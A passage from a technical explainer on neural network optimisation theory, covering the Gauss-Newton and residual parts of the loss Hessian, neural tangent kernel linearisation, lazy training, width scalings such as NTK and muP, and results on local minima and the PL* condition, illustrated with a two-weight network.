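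because the middle term vanishes. No move can lower the loss, so every stationary point is a global minimum of the linearised loss.

That minimum may still be high, because error along an eigenvector of K(0) with eigenvalue zero never shrinks. Linearising the two-weight network at the origin is an extreme case. The gradient of u is zero there, so the linearised prediction is 0 for all weights and the loss is 1/2 everywhere. The original loss has a saddle at the origin, but the linearised loss is flat, so every point is a global minimum.

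Many researchers suspect that flat minima, around which the loss rises only slowly, generalise better than sharp ones. The linearised model has no flatter or sharper minima to compare, because its Hessian is the same at every minimum. When the two-weight network is linearised at (0.5, 0.5), its minima lie on the line a + b = 2.5 and all have sharpness 0.5. The true network's minima have sharpness of at least 2, with no upper limit. At a step size of 1.5, the linearised model converges smoothly, with the error shrinking to a quarter of its previous value at each step, but no minimum of the true network is stable.

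### Cross-entropy loss

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared loss. The network outputs a score z_k for each class, a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, write the split for a general loss:

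∇²L = J^T H_z J + sum over k of (∂L/∂z_k) ∇²z_k.

Here J has one row for each score of each example, k indexes these scores, and H_z contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. For squared loss, H_z is the identity matrix. For cross-entropy, an example with predicted probabilities p = (p_1, p_2, ...) contributes the block diag(p) - pp^T, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the Gauss-Newton part still has no negative curvature. The derivative ∂L/∂z_k replaces the residual, and equals p_k - 1 for the correct class and p_k for the others.

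The non-zero eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton part are now those of K H_z, so they depend on the current probabilities as well as the kernel.

Suppose there are two classes and a single score, and let p be the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The Gauss-Newton part has a factor of p(1 - p), and the residual part has a factor of size 1 - p. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the first factor falls from 0.25 to 0.0099 and the second from 0.5 to 0.01. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) proves that the sharpness tends to zero as the network approaches a perfect fit. But the ratio of the first factor to the second is p, so with cross-entropy, unlike squared loss, a good fit does not by itself make the residual part small compared with the Gauss-Newton part.

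The training loss of a linearised network is still convex under cross-entropy, but its curvature varies with the weights. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, point out that the Hessian of the two-class loss is not constant even for a linear predictor. If the predictor can separate the classes perfectly, the loss has no minimum at finite weights. If finite minima exist, they all give the same predicted probabilities, so the Hessian is the same at each of them, whereas with squared loss it is the same at all weights.

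### How the dropped part moves the kernel

Under gradient flow the weights move with velocity -∇L, so the gradient ∇u_i changes at the rate -H_i ∇L. Applying the product rule to K_ij = ∇u_i · ∇u_j gives

dK_ij/dt = -∇L^T H_i ∇u_j - ∇L^T H_j ∇u_i.

Both terms contain a model Hessian, so the kernel cannot change without one. Both also contain ∇L, a sum of residuals times gradients, so the kernel stops changing once the network fits the data. (*Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019) continues from here to an infinite chain of such equations.)

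*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) proves that the kernel of a differentiable model is the same at all weights only if the model is linear in them. This is not obvious, because the kernel depends only on the lengths of the gradients and the angles between them, which would stay the same if the gradients all rotated together. A non-linear network can have a nearly constant kernel in the region that training explores, but not an exactly constant one everywhere.

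The prediction equation du/dt = -Kr contains no model Hessian, and it is exact. At given weights, the speed of the predictions therefore depends only on K. Their acceleration does not:

d²u/dt² = K² r - (dK/dt) r.

A frozen kernel keeps the first term and drops the second. In the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5), the first term is -0.1875, so the linearised prediction slows down from the start. But K is growing at a rate of 0.75, which makes the second term 0.5625. The true acceleration is the sum of the two terms, 0.375, so the actual network's prediction speeds up.

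The residual part of the loss Hessian is built from the same model Hessians, and there is an exact link between the two. Writing S for the residual part, and multiplying dK/dt by r from both sides,

r^T (dK/dt) r = -2 ∇L^T S ∇L.

If the residual part curves the loss downwards along the gradient, the kernel grows in the direction of the current error, which speeds up training. If it curves the loss upwards, the kernel shrinks in that direction. Both cases occur in the two-weight network. From (0.5, 0.5), the residual part contributes a curvature of -0.75 along the gradient, and K rises, with the fastest growth when the prediction passes 0.5. From (0.5, -0.5), it contributes +1.25, and K falls towards zero as the weights approach the saddle.

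Since K equals the sharpness at a minimum of this network, the growing kernel leads to a sharper end point than its initial value would suggest. (Sharpness rises in many real networks too.)

### How large the two parts are in real networks

The relative size of the two parts depends on whether one measures them by their largest eigenvalue or by their Frobenius norm. The largest eigenvalue matters for the step size. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared eigenvalues, so it also includes the contribution of many small ones.

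Even in infinitely wide networks with a constant kernel, the residual part of the Hessian does not vanish completely while there is still an error to correct. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, calculated the sums of successive powers of the eigenvalues. For the residual part, the sum of squares stays above zero during this time, but the sums of third and higher powers vanish. Such a matrix has a huge number of tiny eigenvalues of both signs. For example, 10,000 eigenvalues of size 0.01 have squares that add up to 1, but their fourth powers add up to only 0.0001. A constant kernel therefore requires only the largest eigenvalues of the residual part to become negligible.

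Jacot and colleagues also proved that the two parts act on almost perpendicular sets of weight directions in this limit, so the eigenvalues of one barely affect those of the other. They tested the theory on networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 neurons each, trained on 256 small images of digits, and the averages over 250 trials closely matched the predictions. The residual part visibly affected only the first two sums, and only early in training.

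Dividing the network's output by the square root of its width, and raising the learning rate to compensate, changes the balance. Under this scaling, the kernel changes during training even at infinite width. At the start of training, the scaling multiplies the residual part by the square root of the width relative to the Gauss-Newton part, so the residual part dominates the Frobenius norm. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this dominance may be characteristic of networks whose kernel changes during training, though their calculation covers only the start of training.

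*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) measured the Frobenius norm of the residual part as a share of the full Hessian's norm. The networks were small, used the smooth activation tanh, and were trained to classify 1,617 images of handwritten digits. The share fell steeply during training and then levelled off. It increased with depth, from one to eight layers, and changed only slightly with width, in no consistent direction. The result for width is compatible with the idea that wide networks are almost linear, because the residual's Frobenius norm need not shrink as a network widens, and these networks had at most 128 neurons per layer.

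The Gauss-Newton part matches the full Hessian better when the two are compared by their largest eigenvalues. In *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026), these eigenvalues stayed close for most of training after the first 100 updates. The paper also proves that, for a ReLU network with two trained weight matrices, they differ by at most the average of ‖r‖‖x‖ as long as no neuron switches on or off, where ‖r‖ is the length of the error and ‖x‖ is the length of the input.

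In a ReLU network of this kind, the only nonzero second derivatives away from the kinks are mixed ones between different layers, as in u = ab. There is also curvature at the kinks. Dauphin and colleagues describe the second derivative of a ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at zero, which standard programs replace with zero. Measured Hessians of ReLU networks therefore omit the curvature from neurons switching on and off, which Du and colleagues had to bound in their two-layer proof.

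The most detailed measurements for language models come from Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a network with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens (word fragments), with batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. At three points in each run, they estimated the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian and of its Gauss-Newton part, down to about a millionth of the largest. The largest eigenvalues of the two matrices agreed at every batch size. At higher ranks, the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues fell roughly in proportion to i^(-0.96), where i is the rank, while those of the full Hessian fell more slowly, roughly in proportion to i^(-0.65). With a tenfold increase in rank, the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues shrink by a factor of about 9 and the Hessian eigenvalues by about 4.5. This is consistent with a residual part made up mostly of many small eigenvalues,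 as in the infinite-width theory, although a real language model is far from that limit.

The agreement among the largest eigenvalues does not carry over to the optimiser that trained the model. Adam, the standard choice for language models, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so the Hessian must be rescaled in the same way to give the relevant curvature. Meterez and colleagues found that the rescaled Hessian's negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and significantly larger at 1,024. The Gauss-Newton part has no negative eigenvalues, so these come from the residual part. Almost all of them belonged to one type of layer, and they suspect the cause is neurons that have nearly stopped responding. Such neurons have tiny gradients, so Adam's division magnifies whatever curvature is left in those directions.

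A residual part with small eigenvalues can still matter to methods that use the Hessian explicitly. Dauphin and colleagues trained an image classifier with a penalty on the length of the gradient, which makes the Hessian appear in every update. Without the penalty, networks with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, both reached 76.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. With the penalty, the GELU network improved and the ReLU network got worse. They then changed only the second derivatives that the software used. A ReLU network with an artificial smooth second derivative almost matched GELU, and a GELU network with its second derivative set to zero did about as poorly as ReLU. Since the functions and their first derivatives stayed the same, the difference must come from the residual part. But plain gradient descent never multiplies by the Hessian, so the experiment does not measure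 how the residual part affects ordinary training.

Hong and colleagues found a similar mismatch between size and effect when they estimated how leaving out training examples would change a network's predictions, which requires inverting the Hessian. They replaced the exact Hessian with four successively cruder approximations, starting with its Gauss-Newton part. After 10 epochs of training, this first replacement caused only 3.5 per cent of the total approximation error but 72 per cent of the total loss in the quality of the estimates. After 1,000 epochs, the figures were 0.04 per cent and 5 per cent.

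## When is it safe to ignore the missing part?

Linearising a network sets its model Hessians to zero. This has little effect on training only if the real model Hessians contribute little to the change in predictions as the weights move. That depends on the sizes of the model Hessians and gradients and on how far the weights move, all of which can change with the width of the network.

### From a small model Hessian to a steady kernel

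Suppose that no eigenvalue of any model Hessian is larger than ε in absolute value within a distance R of the starting weights. The model Hessian is the rate at which a prediction's gradient changes, so in this region the gradient can change by at most εR. A kernel entry is the dot product of two gradients, and Liu and colleagues use this to bound its change:

|K_ij(w) - K_ij(w(0))| ≤ εR(‖∇u_i(w(0))‖ + ‖∇u_j(w)‖).

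The prediction itself departs from its linearised version by at most εR²/2.

For the two-weight network u = ab, ε is 1. Training from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1) covers a distance of about 0.71, and the bound on the change in K is then 1.5. K grows by 1.5, so the bound cannot be improved in general.

Conversely, only a linear model has the same kernel at all weights, and this can be proved geometrically. K_ii is the squared length of ∇u_i, so this gradient has the same length c everywhere, and the predictions at two points a distance s apart can differ by at most cs. Along a path that follows the gradient through a point w_0, the prediction changes by c per unit length, so the path must be straight to stay within this bound. If v is any other point with the same prediction as w_0, its prediction differs by cs from that of a point on the line at distance s from w_0, so v must be at least s away from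 that point. This holds for every s in both directions along the line, so v must lie in the plane through w_0 perpendicular to the line. Points with equal predictions therefore form parallel planes, and the prediction is linear.

The proof works only on the whole weight space, because s has to grow without limit. For example, the function u = √(a² + b²) is curved, but its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the origin, so its kernel is constant in any region that avoids the origin. Although a small model Hessian guarantees a nearly constant kernel, we therefore can't infer that the Hessian is small from a kernel that stays constant along one training path.

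### Why width shrinks the model Hessian

Liu and colleagues begin with one hidden layer and a single number x as input:

u = (1/√m)[s_1 σ(w_1 x) + ... + s_m σ(w_m x)].

The activation σ is smooth, each s_p is fixed at +1 or -1, and the weights w_p start as standard Gaussian draws. The first and second derivatives are

∂u/∂w_p = s_p σ'(w_p x) x/√m and ∂²u/∂w_p² = s_p σ''(w_p x) x²/√m.

Each neuron depends only on its own weight, so all mixed second derivatives are zero and the model Hessian is diagonal. Its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, which are at most βx²/√m in absolute value if |σ''| never exceeds β. The squared length of the gradient is x² times the average of σ'(w_p x)² over the neurons, which approaches a positive constant as m grows.

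The entries of the gradient and the diagonal entries of the model Hessian are both of size 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. The squared length of the gradient is a sum of m terms, each of size 1/m, so it is of order 1. The Hessian is diagonal, so its largest eigenvalue is its largest entry, which is around 0.01 with 10,000 neurons. The squares of the eigenvalues still add up to order 1, which is why the Frobenius norm of the residual part need not shrink with width.

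The argument requires an architecture in which the output is a plain weighted sum of the neurons and each activation depends on a single weighted sum of its inputs. A full m-by-m matrix with entries of size 1/√m could have an eigenvalue as large as √m.

With more layers, the model Hessian is no longer diagonal, so Liu and colleagues look instead at how strongly the output depends on each hidden neuron. In the one-layer network, the derivative of u with respect to the output of neuron p is s_p/√m. The vector of these derivatives has length 1, but its largest entry is 1/√m. In deep networks, the largest entry in any layer controls the model Hessian, and the length of the vector controls the gradient.

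Adding a layer does not change this. Backpropagating through it multiplies the derivatives by a random weight matrix divided by √m, so each new derivative is a sum of m terms of size 1/m with random signs. The sum typically has size √m × 1/m = 1/√m, so again no neuron dominates. For any fixed depth, the largest eigenvalue of the model Hessian shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors. Convolutional and residual networks behave the same way.

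Depth affects the factor multiplying 1/√m. Zhu, Liu and Belkin (2022), in *Transition to Linearity of General Neural Networks with Directed Acyclic Graph Architecture*, extend the result to almost any feedforward wiring, with a bound of order (log m + R)^(L²)/√m for L layers. With R = 2 and L = 5, the power of R alone is about 34 million, so the bound falls below 1 only at widths above 10^15. Real networks can be much closer to linear than this bound guarantees. Zhu and colleagues trained a three-layer network with half its connections randomly removed on 10 images, at widths from 2 to 4,096, and the relative change in the kernel fell roughly like 1/√m.

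These bounds require a smooth activation. Zhu and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU too, since smooth functions can approximate it arbitrarily closely. But β grows near the kink as the approximation improves, so this bound does not apply directly to ReLU.

### Do the weights barely move?

A common explanation for the constant kernel is that the weights of a wide network barely move. A wider version of the two-weight network shows what is wrong with it:

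u = (1/√m)(a_1 b_1 + ... + a_m b_m).

Its model Hessian has eigenvalues 1/√m and -1/√m, and its kernel for a single example is K = (1/m)(a_1² + b_1² + ... + a_m² + b_m²). Standard Gaussian weights make K close to 2. Gradient flow keeps K² - 4u²/m constant, so if training starts with u = 0 and K = 2, and the target is 1, K ends at √(4 + 4/m).

| Width m | Largest eigenvalue of the model Hessian | Typical movement of one weight | Distance moved by the whole weight vector | Growth of K |
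|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 41% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.005% |

Each weight moves less and less, by an amount of order 1/√m, but the vector as a whole travels about as far at width 10,000 as at width 1. It has to. Liu and colleagues point out that a prediction cannot change faster than its gradient allows, so the distance is at least |u(0) - y| divided by the largest gradient length along the way. Here that is about 1/√2, or 0.71, in a wide network. What keeps the kernel steady over this distance is the shrinking model Hessian. (K changes even less than the general bound allows, because gradient descent does not head in the direction where the model curves most.)

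The distance also depends on how the weights are scaled. Many programs start with weights of variance 1/m and leave out the factors of 1/√m. With this scaling, the whole weight vector moves a distance of order 1/√m, while the largest eigenvalue of the model Hessian grows like √m. The curvature times the squared distance is of order 1/√m under either scaling, so it is a better guide than the distance alone.

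### The lazy-training criterion

Chizat and colleagues approach the question by comparing two effects of a single gradient step. The step lowers the loss by a fraction of about eta ‖∇L‖²/L. It also changes the Jacobian by a fraction of at most about eta ‖∇L‖B/‖J‖, where B is the greatest curvature of the vector of predictions along any unit direction in weight space. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the Jacobian has changed much. For squared loss, this is guaranteed if

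kappa = ‖r(0)‖ B/‖J‖² is much smaller than 1.

(This kappa is unrelated to the standard deviation of the starting weights, for which the earlier sections used the same letter.)

The largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton part of the loss Hessian is ‖J‖², and no eigenvalue of the residual part exceeds ‖r(0)‖B. So when kappa is small, the residual part, which the kernel analysis drops, starts out small compared with the Gauss-Newton part, which it keeps.

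The two-weight network's kernel quadruples during training from (0.5, 0.5), where kappa is 1.5, but grows by only 13 per cent from (1.94, 0), where kappa is about 0.27. Chizat and colleagues also show that, after a training time equivalent to N steps, the gap between the true and linearised predictions is at most about N²kappa times the initial error. If kappa is 0.001, the gap after 10 steps is therefore at most about 10 per cent of the initial error. A different bound holds for the whole of training if the smallest eigenvalue of K(0) is positive and the network starts with zero output.

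Scaling up a network's output can make kappa small without widening the network. Multiplying the output by alpha multiplies B by alpha and K by alpha². If the initial output is zero, the initial error stays the same, so kappa falls in proportion to 1/alpha. For example, the two-weight network at (√2, 0) has u = 0 and K = 2. With its output multiplied by 10, its kernel grows by 0.5 per cent during training, as does that of the 100-neuron network in the table. Its weights travel only 0.07 in total, a tenth as far as the larger network's.

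Liu and colleagues argue that this mechanism does not explain why ordinary wide networks become linear. They split kappa into the initial error ‖r(0)‖ and the ratio B/‖J‖². Multiplying the output by alpha is the same as dividing the targets by alpha, so in their reading rescaling makes the initial error small and leaves the ratio unchanged. In a wide network, the initial error stays of order 1 and the ratio shrinks because the model Hessian shrinks. They add that such networks normally start with outputs of order 1, whereas rescaling needs initial outputs near zero.

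Part of this disagreement is bookkeeping. If the targets stay as they are, the rescaled two-weight network has the same initial error as before and a ratio ten times smaller. Chizat and colleagues also have a separate result for two-layer networks that does not depend on rescaling a fixed model. If alpha(m) is the factor in front of the sum over neurons, kappa is at most of order

1/√m + 1/(m alpha(m)).

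Both terms vanish as the network widens if alpha(m) = 1/√m, but the second term stays at 1 if alpha(m) = 1/m. However, Liu and colleagues are right that small weight movements are not the general explanation for near-linearity, since their wide networks are nearly linear throughout a region of any fixed radius.

### Networks that stay curved at any width

Passing the output through a non-linear function φ is enough to keep the model Hessian large. For the new prediction φ(u), it is

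φ''(u) ∇u ∇u^T + φ'(u) H,

where H is the model Hessian of u. The second term vanishes with width, but the first has size |φ''(u)| ‖∇u‖², which stays of order 1. The kernel for a single example is φ'(u)² K, so it changes as the prediction moves towards its target, even if K does not. For example, let φ be the logistic function, which turns scores into probabilities and has slope p(1 - p) at probability p. Training from p = 0.5 to a target of 0.9 lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.09 and cuts the kernel by 87 per cent, however wide the network.

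Liu and colleagues tested this on 60 numbers drawn from three clusters, at widths from 30 to a million. With a linear output, the kernel of a network with one hidden layer became nearly constant as the width grew. With softmax or another non-linear function called swish at the output, it changed substantially at every width. (Gradient descent still reached a very low loss, so a changing kernel does not mean that training will fail.)

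In the softmax experiment, the linear and non-linear networks had the same weights throughout a single training run and differed only in whether softmax counted as part of the network or part of the loss. If softmax is part of the loss, as in the earlier formulas for cross-entropy, the kernel of a wide network stays nearly constant and the curvature from softmax appears in H_z. A claim that a classifier has a constant kernel should therefore specify whether it refers to the output before or after softmax.

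A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network has a similar effect. If all signals pass through one neuron, a small change in that neuron shifts every neuron in the next layer together, and their second derivatives can add up. Liu and colleagues proved for one such network, with quadratic activations, that the largest eigenvalue of the model Hessian is likely to stay above a positive constant as the other layers widen. They also trained networks with a middle layer of 3 to 1,000 neurons between two hidden layers of 10,000 neurons each. The middle layer limited how small the change in the kernel could get, and the change fell roughly as one over the square root of that layer's width.

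Zhu and colleagues found that a few neurons with very few inputs do not prevent a network from becoming linear. This is consistent with the bottleneck result, because a one-neuron layer leaves all m neurons in the next layer, not just a few, with a single input.

### Scaling decides whether width helps

Even a wide network with a linear output and no bottleneck can stay far from its linearised version. One example is the wide version of the two-weight network with the factor 1/√m replaced by 1/m, and the learning rate multiplied by m so that the prediction still moves at a speed independent of width. The eigenvalues of the model Hessian shrink to ±1/m, but K also shrinks, to about 2/m, so the ratio of curvature to kernel is 1/2 at every width. When the output starts at zero, the kernel grows by 41 per cent whether the network has one neuron or a million.

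Researchers call the version with 1/√m the NTK scaling and the version with 1/m the mean-field scaling. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) studied a family of scalings in which the multiplier and initial variance of each layer, and the learning rate, are powers of the width. They proved that each scaling for which training neither blows up nor leaves the network's function unchanged has exactly one of two limits as the width goes to infinity. Either the network follows a fixed kernel, or its learned features, the outputs of its last hidden layer, change by an amount that does not vanish. The theorem covers networks with tanh or smoothed ReLU activations, trained for a number of steps that does not grow with the width.

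Under the NTK scaling, each hidden neuron's output changes by only about 1/√m, because the gradient reaches it through an output connection of that size. Yang and Hu's maximal update parametrisation (muP) lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

On Karkada's scale between these two regimes, the vector of hidden outputs changes by a length of order m^r in one step, with r = 0 for the NTK scaling and r = 1/2 for muP. In deep linear networks, the first-order term of the first training step is of order 1 and the second-order term is of order m^(2r - 1). At width m = 10,000, the second-order term is therefore about 0.0001 for r = 0, 0.01 for r = 1/4 and 1 for r = 1/2, apart from constants. As width goes to infinity, it vanishes everywhere on the scale except at muP. Karkada also shows that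 multiplying the output by a constant moves a network along the same scale. Starting from the NTK scaling, dividing the output by m^r and multiplying the learning rate by m^(2r) reproduces training at any r. Output scale and width therefore both change the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order term.

Dropping the curvature hurts performance in practice. Yang and Hu proved that in the kernel limit, pretraining a network on one task gives no advantage over random weights when one replaces its output layer and trains it on another. In their tests on word analogies, features from the infinite-width kernel were essentially random, while infinitely wide networks that learn features outperformed both the kernel and finite networks. When Chizat and colleagues forced image classifiers into the lazy regime, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.7 to 61.7 per cent for one widened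 architecture and from 91.0 to 56.7 per cent for another. The lazy versions also reached only 61 and 55 per cent accuracy on the training images, which they attribute to very uneven eigenvalues in the linearised model.

Most engineers use the standard set-up rather than the NTK scaling or muP. The weights start with variance 1/m, with no extra factors, and all layers share one learning rate. Yang and Hu showed that this learning rate must shrink at least as fast as 1/m to avoid instability, which puts very wide networks in the kernel regime. Yet practical networks with this set-up do learn features. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that they do so because they have finite width and use larger steps than the theory allows.

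*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) tests two finite-width explanations for the difference, finds neither sufficient, and traces it to the loss function. With a learning rate of order 1/√m, the outputs grow with width after a single step. Under squared loss, the errors grow with them and training diverges. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each score never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so training stays stable while the hidden layers learn features. In the paper's experiments, the best learning rates for classifiers and language models fell much more slowly than 1/m, commonly at around 1/√m. At width 10,000, 1/√m is 100 times larger than 1/m. So an analysis that assumes squared loss can put a network in the kernel regime even though the same architecture, trained on cross-entropy at its best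 learning rate, is far from it.

The choice of optimiser matters less. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the division between kernel and feature-learning limits to adaptive methods such as Adam, although their kernel limit is a non-linear version of the usual one.

In very deep residual networks, whether the second-order part of a block's change can be ignored depends on how the block's output is scaled. *MuCon* (2026) considers networks of L residual blocks, each with two weight matrices and an output multiplied by L^(-q). With the largest stable updates, the ratio of second-order to first-order change in a block is of order L^(q - 1). For q = 1/2, this ratio is about 0.1 at 100 blocks and approaches zero as L grows, so each block becomes effectively linear in its own weights. For q = 1, the ratio stays of order 1 at any depth.

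## Does the proof show that the loss landscape is benign?

The convergence proof covers only the region that training crosses near its random starting point. Elsewhere, the same loss can have saddles and even local minima that would trap gradient descent. An older line of research tried to prove the stronger claim that the loss has no traps anywhere, so any method that follows local slopes must succeed.

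### Local minima and strict saddles

At a stationary point the gradient is zero. The point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does. A stationary point with points of both higher and lower loss nearby is a saddle. At a strict saddle the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so a small step along the corresponding eigenvector lowers the loss.

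*Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (Ma, 2021) turns this into a condition with three constants. It requires that at every point, either the gradient has length at least alpha, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of -beta or below, or a local minimum lies within distance gamma. Under this condition, stochastic gradient descent and several other methods find a local minimum in time polynomial in the number of weights, 1/alpha, 1/beta and 1/gamma. If all local minima are global, these methods find a global minimum.

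The condition on saddles is essential. The function x² + y³ has zero gradient at the origin, where its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The origin is not a local minimum, because the function falls as y becomes negative, but detecting this requires the third derivative. Ma warns that some functions cannot be optimised efficiently even though all their local minima are global.

The programme works well for some matrix problems. One is to approximate a symmetric matrix M with no negative eigenvalues by xx^T, choosing the vector x to minimise the squared error. The stationary points are zero and the eigenvectors of M, scaled so that their squared length equals their eigenvalue. At a stationary point whose squared length lambda is below the largest eigenvalue, lambda_1, the curvature along the top eigenvector is lambda - lambda_1. This is negative, so the point is a strict saddle. All other stationary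 points are global minima. The programme also works for the two-weight network u = ab with target 1, whose only stationary points are a strict saddle at the origin and the global minima on the curve ab = 1.

### What researchers proved about neural networks

Linear networks have no activation functions and multiply their weight matrices together. Ma reports that Baldi and Hornik in 1989 and Kawaguchi in 2016 proved that all local minima of these networks' squared loss are global. But their saddles need not be strict. For example, when u = abc and the target is 1, the origin is a saddle where every first and second derivative of the loss is zero.

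Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, use the same three-weight network to show another gap. Along the points (-1/k, √k, 1/k), the loss falls steadily as k grows, but only towards 1/2, while the second weight grows without limit. A landscape with no bad local minimum can therefore still have a downhill path along which the loss does not approach its global minimum.

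For non-linear networks, the hope of a benign landscape rested on width. Suppose the last hidden layer has at least n neurons. If its outputs on the n training examples are linearly independent, some choice of output weights fits every target, and the loss is convex in those weights when the earlier layers are fixed. For many activations, a tiny change to the earlier weights can make the outputs independent. So arbitrarily close to any point, there is another point from which a downhill path leads to a global minimum. Classical work on one-hidden-layer sigmoid networks concluded from this that no bad local minima exist.

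The proof does not show that the loss landscape is benign, as an example with one neuron and one training example illustrates. Suppose the neuron has weights a and b and activation z², so that its output is u = ab², and the loss is (u − 1)²/2 for a target of 1. At a = -1 and b = 0 the loss is 1/2. Near this point a is negative, so u is at most zero and the loss is at least 1/2, which makes the point a bad local minimum. But if b is changed to 0.1, raising a reduces the loss until it reaches zero at a = 100.

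Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, refuted the classical result itself. They constructed bad local minima for networks of any depth and width, with almost any inputs. The construction requires enough examples relative to the input dimension and at least two neurons in the last hidden layer. For smooth activations they had to choose the targets specially, although for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and one-dimensional inputs the suitable targets are not isolated cases. For ReLU and similar activations, the construction works for almost all targets. They conclude that the absence of bad local minima may not explain why extra width helps training.

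A weaker result still holds. *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks* (2018) defines a basin as a closed and bounded set of points whose loss is lower than that of all points just outside it. If the last hidden layer has at least n neurons and the activation is continuous, every basin contains a global minimum, but this can fail with n - 1 neurons.

Even so, gradient descent can get stuck in a landscape without bad basins. In the example u = ab², the bad minima fill the half-line where b = 0 and a is negative. The weights can move along it at constant loss until a is positive and then descend, so there is no bad basin. Gradient flow does not follow this path, however, because it keeps 2a² - b² constant. From any start with a negative and b² below 2a², a can never reach zero and the weights end up on the half-line. This happens in about 30 per cent of runs if a and b are initially drawn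 from standard Gaussians. Sun and colleagues conjecture that noise would eventually dislodge gradient descent from the bad minima of wide networks.

### Teachers, students and extra neurons

In another test of the programme, a student network is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. The loss is averaged over a Gaussian distribution of inputs, not over a finite training set, so "overparameterised" means that the student has more neurons than the teacher, not more weights than training examples.

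Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied student and teacher networks that add up the outputs of their ReLU neurons. When gradient descent reached a point where the gradient had almost vanished but the loss was still well above zero, they used guaranteed-precision arithmetic to prove that a true local minimum lay close by. They proved that such bad minima exist for students and teachers of equal width, from 6 to 20 neurons, and for some students with one extra neuron. In 1,000 runs per combination of widths, they found no bad minima when the student had two or more extra neurons.

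Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) describe these minima in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. Some of the student's neurons point away from the teacher's neurons, and the others compensate for the resulting error until the gradient vanishes. With a 17-neuron teacher and 10,000 random starts per width, the runs ended as follows.

| Neurons pointing the wrong way | Student with 17 neurons | 18 neurons | 19 neurons |
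|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

Adding one neuron removes the simplest kind of bad minimum, but more complicated ones remain. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because Huang and colleagues report in a separate comparison of training methods that only 77.5 per cent of gradient descent runs with 19 neurons succeeded.

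Adding neurons doesn't always remove bad minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a three-neuron teacher with two-dimensional inputs for which bad minima exist at every student width from three upwards. Adding a trainable linear connection from input to output removes them, because max(0, z) equals |z|/2 + z/2 and the new connection can represent the linear part. They proved that, with this connection, no bad minima with non-negative output weights remain whenever the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane, its output weights are positive and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. The landscape therefore depends on the architecture and the target as well as the number of neurons.

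### From the kernel to the PL* condition

The kernel proof replaces a search for traps with an inequality. Since the squared gradient norm equals r^T K r,

‖∇L‖² ≥ lambda_min(K) ‖r‖² = 2 lambda_min(K) L,

where lambda_min(K) is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If this eigenvalue is at least some positive number lambda throughout a region, the squared gradient norm there is at least mu times the loss, with mu = 2 lambda. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, call this the PL* condition, after a similar inequality by Polyak and Łojasiewicz. (They state it with mu = lambda, which is weaker but also true.)

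Where the condition holds, a stationary point must have zero loss, so the region contains no saddles with positive loss and no bad minima. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate of ‖∇L‖², which is at least mu L, so it is at most exp(-mu t) L(0). The condition also limits how far the weights travel. For every unit of distance, the square root of the loss falls by at least √mu/2, so the path is no longer than

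2 √(L(0)/mu) = ‖r(0)‖/√lambda.

If the condition holds in a ball of this radius around the start, gradient flow stays in the ball and converges to a point with zero loss. The existence of such a point follows from the condition and need not be assumed. Liu and colleagues prove a similar theorem for gradient descent with finite steps, which requires a larger ball and a small enough step size.

If the two-weight network starts at (3, 0), the residual is -1. Within a distance of 0.4, K is at least 2.6² = 6.76, so the path can be at most 1/2.6, or about 0.385, long. Gradient flow ends at about (3.02, 0.33), a distance of 0.33 from the start. The theorem doesn't apply from (0.5, 0.5). The nearest solution, (1, 1), is 0.71 away, but so is the origin, where K is zero, so the condition fails in any ball around the starting point that contains a solution. Gradient flow from (0.5, 0.5) still converges,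 which shows that the condition is sufficient for success but not necessary.

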